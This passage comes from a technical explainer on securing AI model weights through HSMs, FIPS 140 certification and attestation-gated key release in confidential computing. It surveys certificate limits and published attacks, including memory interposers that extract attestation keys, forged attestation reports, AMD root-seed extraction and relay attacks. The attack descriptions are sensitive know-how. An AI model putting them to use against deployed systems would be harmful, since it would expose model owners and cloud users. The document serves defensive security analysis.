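The certificate covers only the firmware versions that the laboratory tested. Firmware 1.7.101 is not on the list, so the certificate wouldn't cover an HSM running it, even though the change might be tiny or an improvement.

The certificate also lists the approved algorithms, including AES for wrapping keys. A device may contain other algorithms, as long as it keeps them for a separate mode. The certificate covers only the approved mode, so it doesn't apply when a buyer uses an unapproved algorithm on a certified HSM. A Level 3 device has to indicate when the approved mode is on.

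The details are in the security policy, a public document that the vendor writes for each device. AWS's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2024), which covers a later version of the same HSM, gives the rating for each area and states that AWS's customers cannot access the HSM directly. A model owner therefore can't check the device's firmware version and must trust AWS to run the certified one.

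Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026) is an interview with Mariia Bakhtina, who studies security certificates at Masaryk University. She suggests that buyers first look for the exact product and version, the level, the tested configuration and whatever the vendor declared out of scope, which can take someone new to the scheme more than an hour. She also warns that the certification document describes the product on one past date, and that researchers have found serious flaws in certified products.

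### What happened on 21 September 2026

A certificate normally stays on NIST's Active list for five years. NIST gave the AWS certificate only three years and four months because it had set a common end date for all FIPS 140-2 certificates. The successor standard, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019, and the CMVP stopped accepting new devices under FIPS 140-2 in April 2022.

NIST has scheduled all FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to the Historical list on 22 September 2026 (*FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*). The US Election Assistance Commission gave the same date in *Use of "Historical" FIPS modules* (June 2026) and called the change a challenge for its testing of voting systems. Ivezic's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, published on 21 September 2026, also gives that date.

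These sources establish the schedule, but none of them is a NIST record that the move happened. NIST's list of modules under review on 30 November is consistent with the schedule, because all 172 named entries are for FIPS 140-3, but it doesn't cover certificates already issued. An owner who relies on a particular HSM should check its status on the module's certificate page.

Historical and revoked certificates have very different consequences for a federal agency:

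| Status | New systems | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Allowed | Allowed |
| Historical | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Revoked | Not allowed | Not allowed |

If an agency has to encrypt data and uses an unvalidated product, NIST treats the data as if it were in plaintext. This is a compliance rule, and a certificate's move to Historical status on 22 September does not physically change the HSM or make it easier for an attacker to open.

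The change does more harm over time because the vendor can no longer keep the certificate up to date. Under a rule from July 2016, NIST accepts only administrative updates to Historical entries, such as new contact details. If the vendor fixes a flaw in the HSM's firmware, it can't add the new version to the old certificate. The owner then has to choose between the certified firmware with the flaw and the fixed firmware without a certificate. For a wrapping key that protects a valuable model, the fixed firmware is clearly the better choice.

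A certificate can also become Historical because of one algorithm. According to NIST's *Archived Notices*, the CMVP decided in December 2017 to move to Historical status every certificate that included an older method of wrapping keys with AES or the older cipher Triple-DES. Vendors had until mid-2018 to update the paperwork for devices that didn't need technical changes. An HSM's main job in protecting encrypted weights is wrapping the data key, so anyone checking one should look at its key-wrapping method as well as its level.

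### What FIPS 140-3 changes at Level 3

The new standard, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012. NIST describes the major technical changes as few, but two of them concern attacks by someone with physical access to the HSM, which a hostile data-centre operator would have.

| Subject | FIPS 140-2, Level 3 | FIPS 140-3, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme temperature and voltage | No requirement | Built-in protection or testing |
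| Attacks that don't open the device | Vendor's description, no test | Tests in the standard, but N/A on AWS's certificate |
| Keys that a person carries | Encrypted or split | Encrypted, split or through a trusted channel |

The first change brings a Level 4 requirement down to Level 3. According to a 2019 summary by atsec, a company that tests cryptographic products, a Level 3 device now needs either protection against abnormal temperature and voltage or testing under those conditions. Level 4 devices must have the built-in protection, defences against deliberately induced faults, and multi-factor login. The temperature and voltage requirement seems to be in force, because AWS's FIPS 140-3 security policy rates the HSM's physical security at Level 3.

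The second change concerns non-invasive attacks and is weaker in practice. These attacks extract a key without opening the device, for example by measuring how its power use varies during a calculation. FIPS 140-2 put them under "mitigation of other attacks", where the vendor only had to document its defences. The new standard gives them their own area and, according to atsec's summary, requires tests of the defences at Levels 3 and 4.

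However, NIST's *Certificate #4884* (2024) gives the AWS HSM an overall Level 3 under FIPS 140-3 but marks non-invasive security "N/A", which doesn't lower the overall rating. An HSM could therefore reach Level 3 in November 2024 without passing the non-invasive security tests. Until NIST enforces these tests, an owner should check the non-invasive entry, because the overall level doesn't show whether a laboratory has measured the device's power use.

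Under a caveat in the same certificate, the CMVP gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the HSM, or of keys that depend on them. It's therefore safer to generate the wrapping key in the HSM. If the owner of our model generates it on an office computer with a poor source of random numbers and then imports it, the HSM will protect a key that an attacker might be able to guess.

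### The queue for new certificates

Many vendors needed a FIPS 140-3 certificate before the old ones expired, and the CMVP couldn't review all their modules in time. In July 2026, FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules in review, 234 in laboratory testing and 614 that had completed the process. FedRAMP gives the total for the first two groups as 521, but they add up to 519.

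NIST listed 181 modules in process at the end of November. If FedRAMP's figure of 285 came from the same list, the queue had shrunk by more than a third. The list includes HSMs from Thales, Entrust, IBM, Marvell, Utimaco and Securosys. A listed product may already have a certificate, because vendors also submit new versions of certified products.

To speed things up, NIST introduced interim validations in June 2024 for modules that vendors had submitted before that year. They last two years instead of five. A cloud company whose HSM still has no new certificate has three options, according to FedRAMP:

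- Switch to a different module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate.
- Keep the module with the Historical certificate until the new version gets its certificate, and record this as an open vulnerability.
- Switch early to the new version, before it has a certificate, and record that as an open vulnerability.

FedRAMP refuses to recommend one of these options and leaves the risk to the cloud company. A private model owner has the same options without the paperwork. The first is the safest if a suitable HSM exists, but moving a wrapping key to another vendor's device is also risky, especially if the owner has destroyed the unencrypted weights. Of the other two, the better choice is probably whichever version still gets security fixes.

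### The HSMs behind the cloud key services

AWS states that its key service uses FIPS 140-3 Level 3 HSMs everywhere except in its two Chinese regions, where it uses HSMs certified by a Chinese authority. The FIPS 140-3 certificate, number 4884, covers firmware 1.8.104. It was an interim validation with a sunset date of 17 November 2026.

Thirteen days after that date, NIST still listed three submissions for the AWS HSM as in process. Two were in review, and the third was waiting for AWS or its laboratory to resubmit it. One may be intended to replace the interim certificate, but the list gives no version numbers. AWS may also have obtained an extension. A buyer who needs an Active certificate should check the certificate's status before relying on AWS's general statement, which could have been true when AWS wrote it but out of date two years later.

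AWS also rents out dedicated HSMs through CloudHSM. According to Encryption Consulting, a security consultancy, the current type runs on Marvell hardware with a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate. The older type's certificate became Historical on 4 January 2026, more than eight months before the general deadline. Marvell's LS2 HSM family was among the products under review in November.

ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports that Thales' US subsidiary received a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate in July 2026 for its Luna T-Series, which the company calls the first US-made HSMs to get one. Whether buying an HSM or using one from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Google, the owner should ask for the certificate number, the firmware version in use and the sunset date. The owner can then look up the rest on NIST's website.

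### Why post-quantum support matters for weights copied today

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main public-key methods now in use. NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-KEM for establishing shared keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that NIST also set out deadlines in October 2026 for moving away from the old methods.

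Few certified products support the replacements so far. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) found ML-KEM or ML-DSA in only 23 (2.7%) of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records counted in December. Of those 23, 17 were software and six were HSMs. ML-KEM appears in 22 of them and ML-DSA in 14.

Certification takes time even when the software is ready. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, added both algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate about 19 months later. Vendors then have to build the certified version into their products. AWS's 2024 certificate lists RSA and elliptic-curve key exchange, but not ML-KEM.

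In our example, the weights are encrypted with a 256-bit AES data key, which would take about 2^128 steps to find even with the best known quantum search method. If the wrapping key is also a 256-bit AES key, a thief who copies the 15 pieces and the wrapped data key today gains little from a future quantum computer. But if the wrapping key is an RSA key pair, as in Microsoft's example, the thief can keep the copies until a quantum computer can break RSA.

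The operator can also capture the data key each time it crosses the operator's network, encrypted to the TEE's temporary public key. If that public key uses RSA or elliptic curves, the operator can record the message and decrypt it years later. Deleting the wrapping key in the meantime wouldn't help, because decrypting the recorded message doesn't require it.

ML-KEM would protect that message, but the program in the TEE would have to support it. The HSM would also have to support it if it encrypts the outgoing key itself, though the key service's software can do that step instead. ML-DSA is less urgent for weights copied today, because a forged signature on an attestation report is useful only while the key service still accepts such reports. The attacker would need the quantum computer at that time.

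How much this matters depends on how long the weights need to stay secret. Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA, and a model from 2026 will probably have lost most of its commercial value long before a thief who kept the encrypted weights can decrypt them. An owner who worries about misuse has more reason to act now, because a model that can help someone build a weapon will still be able to do so in fifteen years.

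## What does a Level 3 certificate leave unproven?

A Level 3 certificate covers a key only while the key is inside the HSM, and attestation-gated release sends a usable key out. In our example, the data key ends up on a server whose main processor has a Level 1 certificate or none. The Level 3 certificate also doesn't show that the HSM's firmware is free of bugs, that only the right people can use the HSM, or that the owner generated the keys properly. Researchers have extracted keys from certified devices, including a Level 3 HSM.

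### Where Level 3 stops

Level 3 covers only the part of a release that happens inside the HSM, where the device unwraps the data key or, in Microsoft's design, prepares the wrapping key for export. In the method named in Microsoft's sample response, the HSM creates a temporary AES key, encrypts the exported key with it, and encrypts the temporary key with the virtual machine's RSA public key. Once the virtual machine decrypts the exported key, that key's safety depends on other hardware.

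The data key does not leave the virtual machine, but the weights a thief wants are in plaintext in the GPUs' memory.

| Place | Secrets in usable form | FIPS validation |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | Wrapping key, and briefly the data key | Level 3 |
| Key service software around the HSM | Possibly the data key | Outside the HSM's certificate |
| AMD server processor | Data key and weights | Level 1, for its cryptographic coprocessor |
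| Intel server processor | Data key and weights | None on Intel's public list |
| NVIDIA H100 | Weights | Level 2 |
| NVIDIA B200 or B300 | Weights | Outside the H100's certificate |

### What the receiving chips have been certified for

AMD has certificates for two generations of server processors. NIST's *Certificate #4941* (2025) covers the cryptographic coprocessor in seven models of the "Genoa" generation, at Level 1. AMD (2025) reports the same overall level for the newer "Turin" generation, for which the laboratory tested one processor model with one firmware version. The Turin coprocessor has no login, and its physical security is also Level 1, which requires little more than production-grade parts.

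AMD says the certified module consists mainly of a small ARM processor, random number hardware, the coprocessor, a supporting security block and some fuses. AMD doesn't mention the engine that encrypts a virtual machine's memory, so the certificate seems to leave out the encryption that hides the data key from the operator. That encryption may well be sound, but an owner can't cite the FIPS certificate as evidence that it is.

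Intel's *Product Security Certification* page lists mostly Level 1 modules for the security engines in its chipsets. No entry names a Xeon server processor or TDX, which Intel's confidential virtual machines use. Intel has committed to making all its products with cryptography "FIPS certifiable" if they reach production in 2024 or later. This means designing them so that Intel or a customer could get them validated later, but it doesn't mean they already have a certificate.

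The GPU can have a higher rating than the processor that controls it. Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, announced in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certificate. An owner should check the H100's security policy to see whether the certified boundary includes the copy engines that decrypt the weights. The certificate doesn't cover Blackwell GPUs, which are different hardware. NVIDIA has also submitted a module for Vera, the CPU in its next generation of systems. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a website where researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia publish certification data, shows that module still under review in early November 2026.

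AWS puts its own Nitro cards in its servers. *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*, from sec-certs, records a Level 1 certificate from June 2026 for a component that encrypts with AES and computes hashes. The certificate lists no signature algorithm, so it can't cover the signing of attestation reports.

FIPS 140 only partly applies to attestation services, because it validates cryptographic modules and deciding whether to trust a machine isn't cryptography. A service such as Microsoft's could check signatures with a validated library and keep its signing key in a validated HSM, but neither certificate would cover its decision to accept a particular measurement. Microsoft's key-release guide requires an HSM for the key but gives no FIPS level for the attestation service, so an owner who needs one has to ask Microsoft.

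Even a higher certificate level for the processor wouldn't prove that a virtual machine is properly isolated from the host. CRN's *Intel*, a news report on a security review of TDX, describes a flaw that Google researchers found and Intel has since patched. The flaw let a malicious host switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and read its entire decrypted state, even after the machine had passed attestation. An attacker who did this to our server would get the data key even though the HSM, its certificate and its physical defences remained intact.

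### Valid requests from the wrong source

In the Help Net Security interview, Bakhtina explains that a FIPS certificate covers only the module within its boundary, not the application or system around it. For a cloud HSM, that system includes the software that decides which requests to pass on. If a thief edits the release policy, the software sends the HSM a valid request, and the HSM correctly carries it out.

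Microsoft's sample code shows how this can happen without a policy edit. The code gives the virtual machine permission only to "release" the key, which requires attestation, but it also creates the key with encryption and decryption enabled. The release policy governs only the key's export, so anyone else with permission to decrypt could probably send the vault the wrapped data key and get it back decrypted, without attestation. An owner should disable operations that the design doesn't need and check who has permission for the rest.

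A Level 3 certificate doesn't cover how the owner's staff use the device. The laboratory can confirm that the device authenticates each administrator individually, but the owner decides who gets the logins. If an operation requires two people's approval and one of them holds both smart cards, the device will accept both approvals. With a cloud HSM, the provider's employees do much of the administration, so the model owner has to rely on the provider's rules and audits.

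### Keys that are weak before they reach the HSM

The certificates for AMD's Genoa coprocessor and AWS's Nitro component have the same caveat about keys from outside the module as the certificate for AWS's HSM. In our example, the caveat matters most for the data key, because the owner may generate that key on the training cluster, where the weights already are, and send it to the HSM only for wrapping.

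Suppose a faulty random number generator on that cluster could produce only 2^40 different keys. The data key would still be 256 bits long and would look random. An attacker with the encrypted weights could try every candidate on a few bytes at the start of a file, where the file format makes the contents predictable. At a billion guesses per second:

2^40 / 10^9 ≈ 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes

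The attacker wouldn't need the HSM, the wrapping key or an attestation report. The owner can avoid this by having the HSM generate the data key. A laboratory has examined the HSM's random number generator, although certified generators have failed too.

### New firmware and unapproved modes

NIST (2025) states on its certificates that they cover modules "as tested", and getting a patched version certified can take a long time. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* for the Nitro component, NIST's public list showed it as under test from 17 September 2024. The certificate came 625 days later, on 4 June 2026.

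Most of that time was spent in the queue. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the same component shows that it waited 329 days for the review to begin. The review took 25 days, followed by about three weeks of questions and answers. An attacker who learns of a flaw can try to exploit it during this time.

Even the exact tested version can operate outside its certificate. AMD's Turin coprocessor switches automatically between approved and unapproved modes, depending on which function a program calls. One set of functions provides approved AES encryption, but a lower-level set runs AES on the same coprocessor and is never approved. The program can check whether an operation was approved by reading a status value, which is 2 after an approved operation.

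AMD also classifies one function for measuring memory as unapproved, because it uses the SHA-384 hash function with a non-standard starting value. That doesn't by itself make the hash weak. But AMD doesn't state whether confidential virtual machines use this function for their launch digests, so a customer can't conclude from the processor's FIPS certificate that validated cryptography produced the digest.

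Side channels, the unintended signals that non-invasive attacks exploit, are a larger gap. AWS's Level 3 HSM, AWS's Nitro component and AMD's coprocessors are all marked "N/A" for non-invasive security, though the vendors may have built in good defences.

### A Level 3 HSM with bugs in its firmware

In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana showed at the Black Hat conference that an attacker could take over an HSM certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3 without opening the device. They worked for Donjon, the security team of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. They didn't name the HSM's manufacturer, but said that major banks and large cloud companies used its products.

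The manufacturer let customers run their own code on the device. The two researchers used this feature to study the firmware, then tested how it handled malformed commands. They found memory errors that an attacker could exploit from outside the device by sending it commands, without logging in. The attacker could extract every secret in the HSM, including the keys and the administrators' credentials.

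A second flaw, in the firmware signature check, let the researchers install modified firmware with a backdoor that survived later updates. After they reported the flaws, the manufacturer fixed them in new firmware.

If our example used an HSM like this, an intruder who could reach its command interface could get the wrapping key and unwrap the data key anywhere. Attestation wouldn't prevent this, because the intruder would bypass the key service. The hard resin and tamper switches that Level 3 requires wouldn't help either. FIPS 140-2 requires documentation of the design and code in a high-level language, but it doesn't require the laboratory to send the firmware large numbers of malformed commands, as Bédrune and Campana did. An owner can reduce the risk by putting the HSM on a network that only the key service can reach.

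### A required self-test that weakened random numbers

Also in 2019, the security company Yubico recalled some of its YubiKey FIPS devices, which are small hardware keys for logging in and signing. They had a FIPS 140-2 certificate at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. Yubico found that the first random values after each power-up could contain predictable data left over from the self-tests that FIPS 140-2 requires at start-up.

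The effect depended on the algorithm. A new 2,048-bit RSA key could contain up to 80 predictable bits, which left most of the key unknown. ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, was more exposed because each signature needs a fresh secret number, and up to 80 of that number's 256 bits could be predictable. An attacker who collected several such signatures might be able to calculate the private key. The attacker would need signatures made just after power-up but wouldn't have to touch the device.

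Yubico said it knew of no theft. It fixed the error in new firmware and offered replacement keys, because users can't update the firmware on a YubiKey. The new version had received its certificate on 30 April, about six weeks before Yubico announced the problem in June.

The same kind of error would be just as harmful in a data-centre HSM as in a YubiKey. The self-tests met the standard's requirements, but the firmware made a mistake in how it reused the memory afterwards. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that a key generated inside the device is random.

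### Fourteen years with a side channel

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon. The time taken by one step in the library's ECDSA code depended on a secret value. Roche measured a chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed and used them to recover the private key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

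Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5. It took a few minutes with the opened device, about €11,000 of equipment and considerable expertise, followed by calculations elsewhere. Yubico listed the YubiHSM 2 FIPS, a small HSM with a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate, among the affected products. Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own in newer firmware, but owners of older devices couldn't install the update.

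The attack recovers ECDSA keys, so it wouldn't expose an AES wrapping key. But an owner who approves program images by signature might keep the signing key in an affected HSM, and a thief who extracted that key could approve a malicious image. The data-centre operator is well placed to carry out the attack if the HSM is on its premises.

### What 5,356 certificates reveal

Three failures are too few to show how common such problems are. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) looked for broader evidence in Common Criteria certificates. Their tool also collects FIPS data, but the results below are about Common Criteria and don't give a failure rate for Level 3 HSMs.

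The Masaryk team collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and matched them to the US government's National Vulnerability Database by vendor, product name and version. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, and 3,114 vulnerabilities in total. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification.

That figure excludes smartcards. The team found only 23 affected smartcard certificates, all because of two well-known flaws, and concluded that the industry mostly doesn't report its problems to this database. This gap matters for HSMs because smartcard chips are among the certified products most like them. Two of the researchers also checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct. The team expects that it missed other vulnerabilities.

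The 59% is the share of vulnerabilities that became public after the product was certified, not the share of products that failed. Some vulnerabilities will always appear later, because a product stays in use for years after its evaluation. The other 41% are in some ways more worrying, because they were already public when the product was certified. Some of those products may have contained the fix, since the matching ignored the last part of the version number. But the team found one vendor that took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before it.

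Updates to a certificate can also leave a flaw in place. Of the 25 updates the researchers read, all issued by vendors after a vulnerability appeared, one changed the manual to keep a vulnerable feature switched off. Several declared the vulnerability outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasons in a report that the public can't see. Bakhtina describes a similar case, in which the evaluation of a certified network camera assumed that the network was trustworthy, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface.

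Certified products can also share parts that their owners don't know about. ROCA, a flaw in how an Infineon library generated RSA keys, affected Estonia's identity cards in 2017. A warning sent to EU governments that June named two products from another company, and the Estonian government didn't learn that its cards were affected until September. Janovsky and colleagues later traced those two products to the chips inside them and found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to the same chips. The certificate for Estonia's cards wasn't among them, because the cards used a different chip with the same library. An owner whose HSM contains another company's chip or library could miss a warning in the same way.

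### How well the defence of certification holds up

Defenders of certification usually say that it keeps out weak designs, makes vendors' claims checkable and gives buyers a minimum standard to insist on. The first claim is plausible but hard to measure. An HSM that sends plaintext keys over a network or uses a home-made cipher in its approved mode shouldn't pass, and each report goes through both an independent laboratory and the CMVP. Flaws that a laboratory catches before certification never reach a vulnerability database, so Janovsky and colleagues' figures leave out this benefit.

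Their data does offer some support. Products with higher overall assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but about as many of them. They measured this with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (higher levels always go with lower values) through 0 (no relationship) to +1. The correlation with overall level was −0.28 for the average severity of a product's vulnerabilities and −0.02 for their number, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

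This might be because stricter evaluation prevents the worst mistakes, or because vendors seek high levels mainly for simple products, which would have fewer serious flaws anyway. The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show how much certification itself reduces the risk. It also found that the most common weaknesses, led by memory errors called buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

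The defence is strongest on claims that outsiders can check. AMD's published security policy lets an outsider know that its coprocessor has no login, that the laboratory tested only one firmware version, and which functions are unapproved. Janovsky and colleagues also cite a study in which Cohney and colleagues discovered critically flawed random number generators by reading FIPS security policies by hand. The laboratories and the CMVP had passed those products even though the policies described the flaw, but publishing the policies allowed someone else to catch it.

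The public can read the security policy but not the firmware's source code or the laboratory's full report. Critics complained about this lack of transparency in both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria in 2012, and Janovsky and colleagues write that it persists.

A minimum standard is still valuable to a buyer who can't take an HSM apart. NIST counts more than 1,000 active modules and describes validation as a security metric for federal purchasing. Without validation, a model owner would have to trust the vendor or pay for its own tests. But two HSMs with the same Level 3 rating can differ greatly in firmware quality. Certification can also cost a vendor hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a missing certificate may mean a small company couldn't afford one.

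NIST's rule that unvalidated cryptography counts as no protection goes too far as a technical judgement, because correct AES code still encrypts without a certificate. Level 3 is a reasonable condition for shortlisting an HSM in our example. To choose between the shortlisted devices, the owner would learn more from how quickly each vendor has fixed past flaws and whether it has let outside researchers attack its firmware.

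## How can an attacker pass the check without running the approved system?

An attacker who has a chip's signing key can forge an attestation report for a program that isn't running, and the key service will accept it. In 2025, researchers extracted such keys from Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. In 2026, two other researchers extracted the secret behind such keys from an older generation of AMD processors, using only software. An attacker without the signing key can still pass off a genuine machine's report as their own if the report isn't firmly tied to the connection.

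### What a stolen signing key is worth

Suppose the operator in our example has the signing key of one of its own servers. It can then sign a report without running a TEE anywhere. The report would contain the approved launch digest, the latest firmware version, today's nonce and the operator's own public key.

The verifier accepts the report because the signature is valid and every field matches. The HSM unwraps the data key, and the key service encrypts it to the operator's public key. The operator already has the 15 encrypted pieces, so it can decrypt the weights on any computer. The HSM has worked correctly, and a Level 4 device would have done the same, because FIPS 140 doesn't cover whether the requester's report is true. The owner's log shows one ordinary release to an approved image.

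A model owner can patch a flawed program, but patching doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a chip's signing key. The attacker can use the key to forge reports for any program, including future ones, and to deceive every other model owner who accepts reports from that chip.

### Three attacks on server memory

Research teams published three attacks in the autumn of 2025, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. The processor encrypts what it sends to a TEE's memory, so the interposer sees only ciphertext. But *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news report, traces all three attacks to the same weakness, which is that the encryption is deterministic:

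ciphertext = Encrypt(memory key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. An observer who can't decrypt the ciphertext can still recognise repeats, and during some calculations those repeats reveal a secret.

Intel's first TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects single programs and didn't have this weakness on PCs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that Intel changed the encryption for servers to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. The newer design also dropped protection against altered or replayed memory.

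| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Processors | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon | Intel 3rd-generation Xeon, AMD processors with DDR4 | Intel 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 |
| TEEs | SGX | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| Access | Physical | Physical | Physical, plus control of the operating system |
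| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | Attestation key | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation keys, a program's signing keys on AMD |
| Forged reports | Yes | Possible on Intel, since the attack can expose attestation keys | Yes on Intel, not shown on AMD |
| GPU attestation | Not reported | Not reported | Passed with another computer's report |

In WireTap, a passive attack, researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The machine had "fully trusted status" at the time, they told The Hacker News (2025), so its security updates hadn't prevented the attack. They then forged reports that Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, describes as indistinguishable from valid ones.

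Battering RAM also interferes with the memory. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. This gets past the start-up checks that defend against BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which needed only $10 of equipment. Intel confirms that Battering RAM lets an attacker read and write SGX-protected memory, and that both Battering RAM and WireTap can expose attestation keys.

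TEE.fail extended the listening attack to the current generation of servers. Earlier work had estimated the equipment cost at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that the attack takes three minutes. Chuang's team extracted the key an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys, again from a fully updated machine. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report.

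The result with NVIDIA's GPUs is the most worrying for our model. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own, while their workload ran without any TEE. They didn't need to extract a key from the GPU. An attacker who can forge the CPU report doesn't have to run the measured software that is supposed to collect the GPU's report.

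### Why AMD fared better, and how much that helps

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, but they don't report obtaining AMD's attestation key. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk says the attack extracted attestation keys from both Intel and AMD, which seems to be a mistake. Intel's processors hold these keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe the traffic, while AMD's processors sign reports in a separate secure processor on the chip.

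An owner who accepts only recent AMD machines therefore avoids the forged Intel reports. If the release policy also accepts Intel machines, an attacker can submit a forged Intel report, so supporting more hardware can make the system less secure.

But the operator may not need to forge anything. In another test, on an Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from a program belonging to the Secret blockchain network. With it they obtained the network's master key, without using the processor's attestation keys. If the operator in our example could recover the virtual machine's temporary private key from memory traffic, it could decrypt the message containing the data key.

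Chuang and colleagues don't report trying this on a program that loads weights. A key that the program uses only once may be harder to capture, but they extracted Intel's key by observing a single signing operation. Their equipment monitors only one memory channel, so it's probably better suited to stealing a 32-byte key than a terabyte of weights.

### The secret behind AMD's firmware versions

AMD's signing keys, which change with the firmware version, come from a chain of hashes that starts with a secret in the chip, the root seed. In simplified form, for one layer of firmware:

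- seed 255 = root seed
- seed 254 = H(seed 255)
- seed 253 = H(seed 254), and so on down to seed 0

Firmware version 8 gets a key based on seed 8. An attacker who takes over that firmware can compute seed 7, but would have to reverse the hash function to get seed 9. The protection fails if the attacker obtains the root seed, because they can compute every other seed from it.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report extracting the root seed from AMD's "Milan" processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, which an administrator can often do remotely. They exploited a flaw in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture to run their own firmware on the secure processor. They also exploited missing write protection on the fuses that store the seed. With the seed, an attacker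 can sign a report for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version no longer keeps them out.

AMD's response to the first flaw, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calls it a legacy attack that firmware from 2021 already prevents. Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply about the fuses, in which an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on the first flaw. This answer works for a company that controls its own firmware, but in our example the operator controls it and could reinstall the vulnerable version. The owner couldn't detect this remotely, because the forged report would show whichever version the policy requires.

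The result comes from a preprint and covers only Milan, so it doesn't show that the newer Genoa and Turin processors have the same problem. The simplest response is to stop releasing keys to Milan machines. Shen and Qin also cite a 2021 attack by Buhren and colleagues, who used physical access to disturb the chip's voltage and extract signing secrets from three generations of AMD processors, including Milan.

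An attacker who controls the secure processor can falsify both the measurements and the report. Flaws in the processor continue to appear. A May bulletin from AMD (2026) describes one that might let a local administrator run code on the processor, and AMD has released firmware that fixes the flaw.

### A genuine machine that answers for another

In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and a real TEE, passes the check with the TEE's genuine report, and takes over the connection. The client then treats the attacker as the TEE.

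Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI workloads, tied the TEE's attestation report to the temporary key of the encrypted connection but not to the connection itself. An attacker who obtained the matching private key could therefore use the report in a connection of their own. According to VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos*, the flaw affected both AMD and Intel machines.

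The researchers who found the flaw reported it in October 2025, and it entered the public catalogue of security flaws (CVE) in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) lists other affected software, including Contrast, whose developer, Edgeless Systems, published its own warning in July 2026.

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection while it is being set up. Using a program that searches models of protocols for attacks, they found all seven open to relaying. The weakest puts only the client's nonce in the report, so an attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine machine and pass back its report without stealing any key. The researchers advise attesting after the connection is set up and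 tying the report to a secret that only the two ends share.

Our key release puts the same two items in the report as Cocos AI did, a nonce and a temporary public key, but it's less exposed because the key service also encrypts the data key to that public key. If the private key has leaked, the attacker can read the data key, but they could do that without a relay. The danger is greater when a key service checks a report and then sends the data key protected only by the connection's encryption. Users' prompts face the same risk if they have no further encryption.

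Researchers disagree about how easily the private key could leak. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that a relay against a well-designed system requires a physical attack, but this conclusion depends on his assumption that the software has no exploitable bugs. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet also consider bugs and systems that supply the private key from outside the TEE. Both cases are realistic enough that an owner should plan for them.

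Sardar, Bu and colleagues compare the relay flaw's score of 7.5 with lower scores for other attacks and call attested connections one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But the scores can't be used to rank the relay flaw against TEE.fail or WireTap, which have no score because the chip makers consider them out of scope.

### When the operator owns the building

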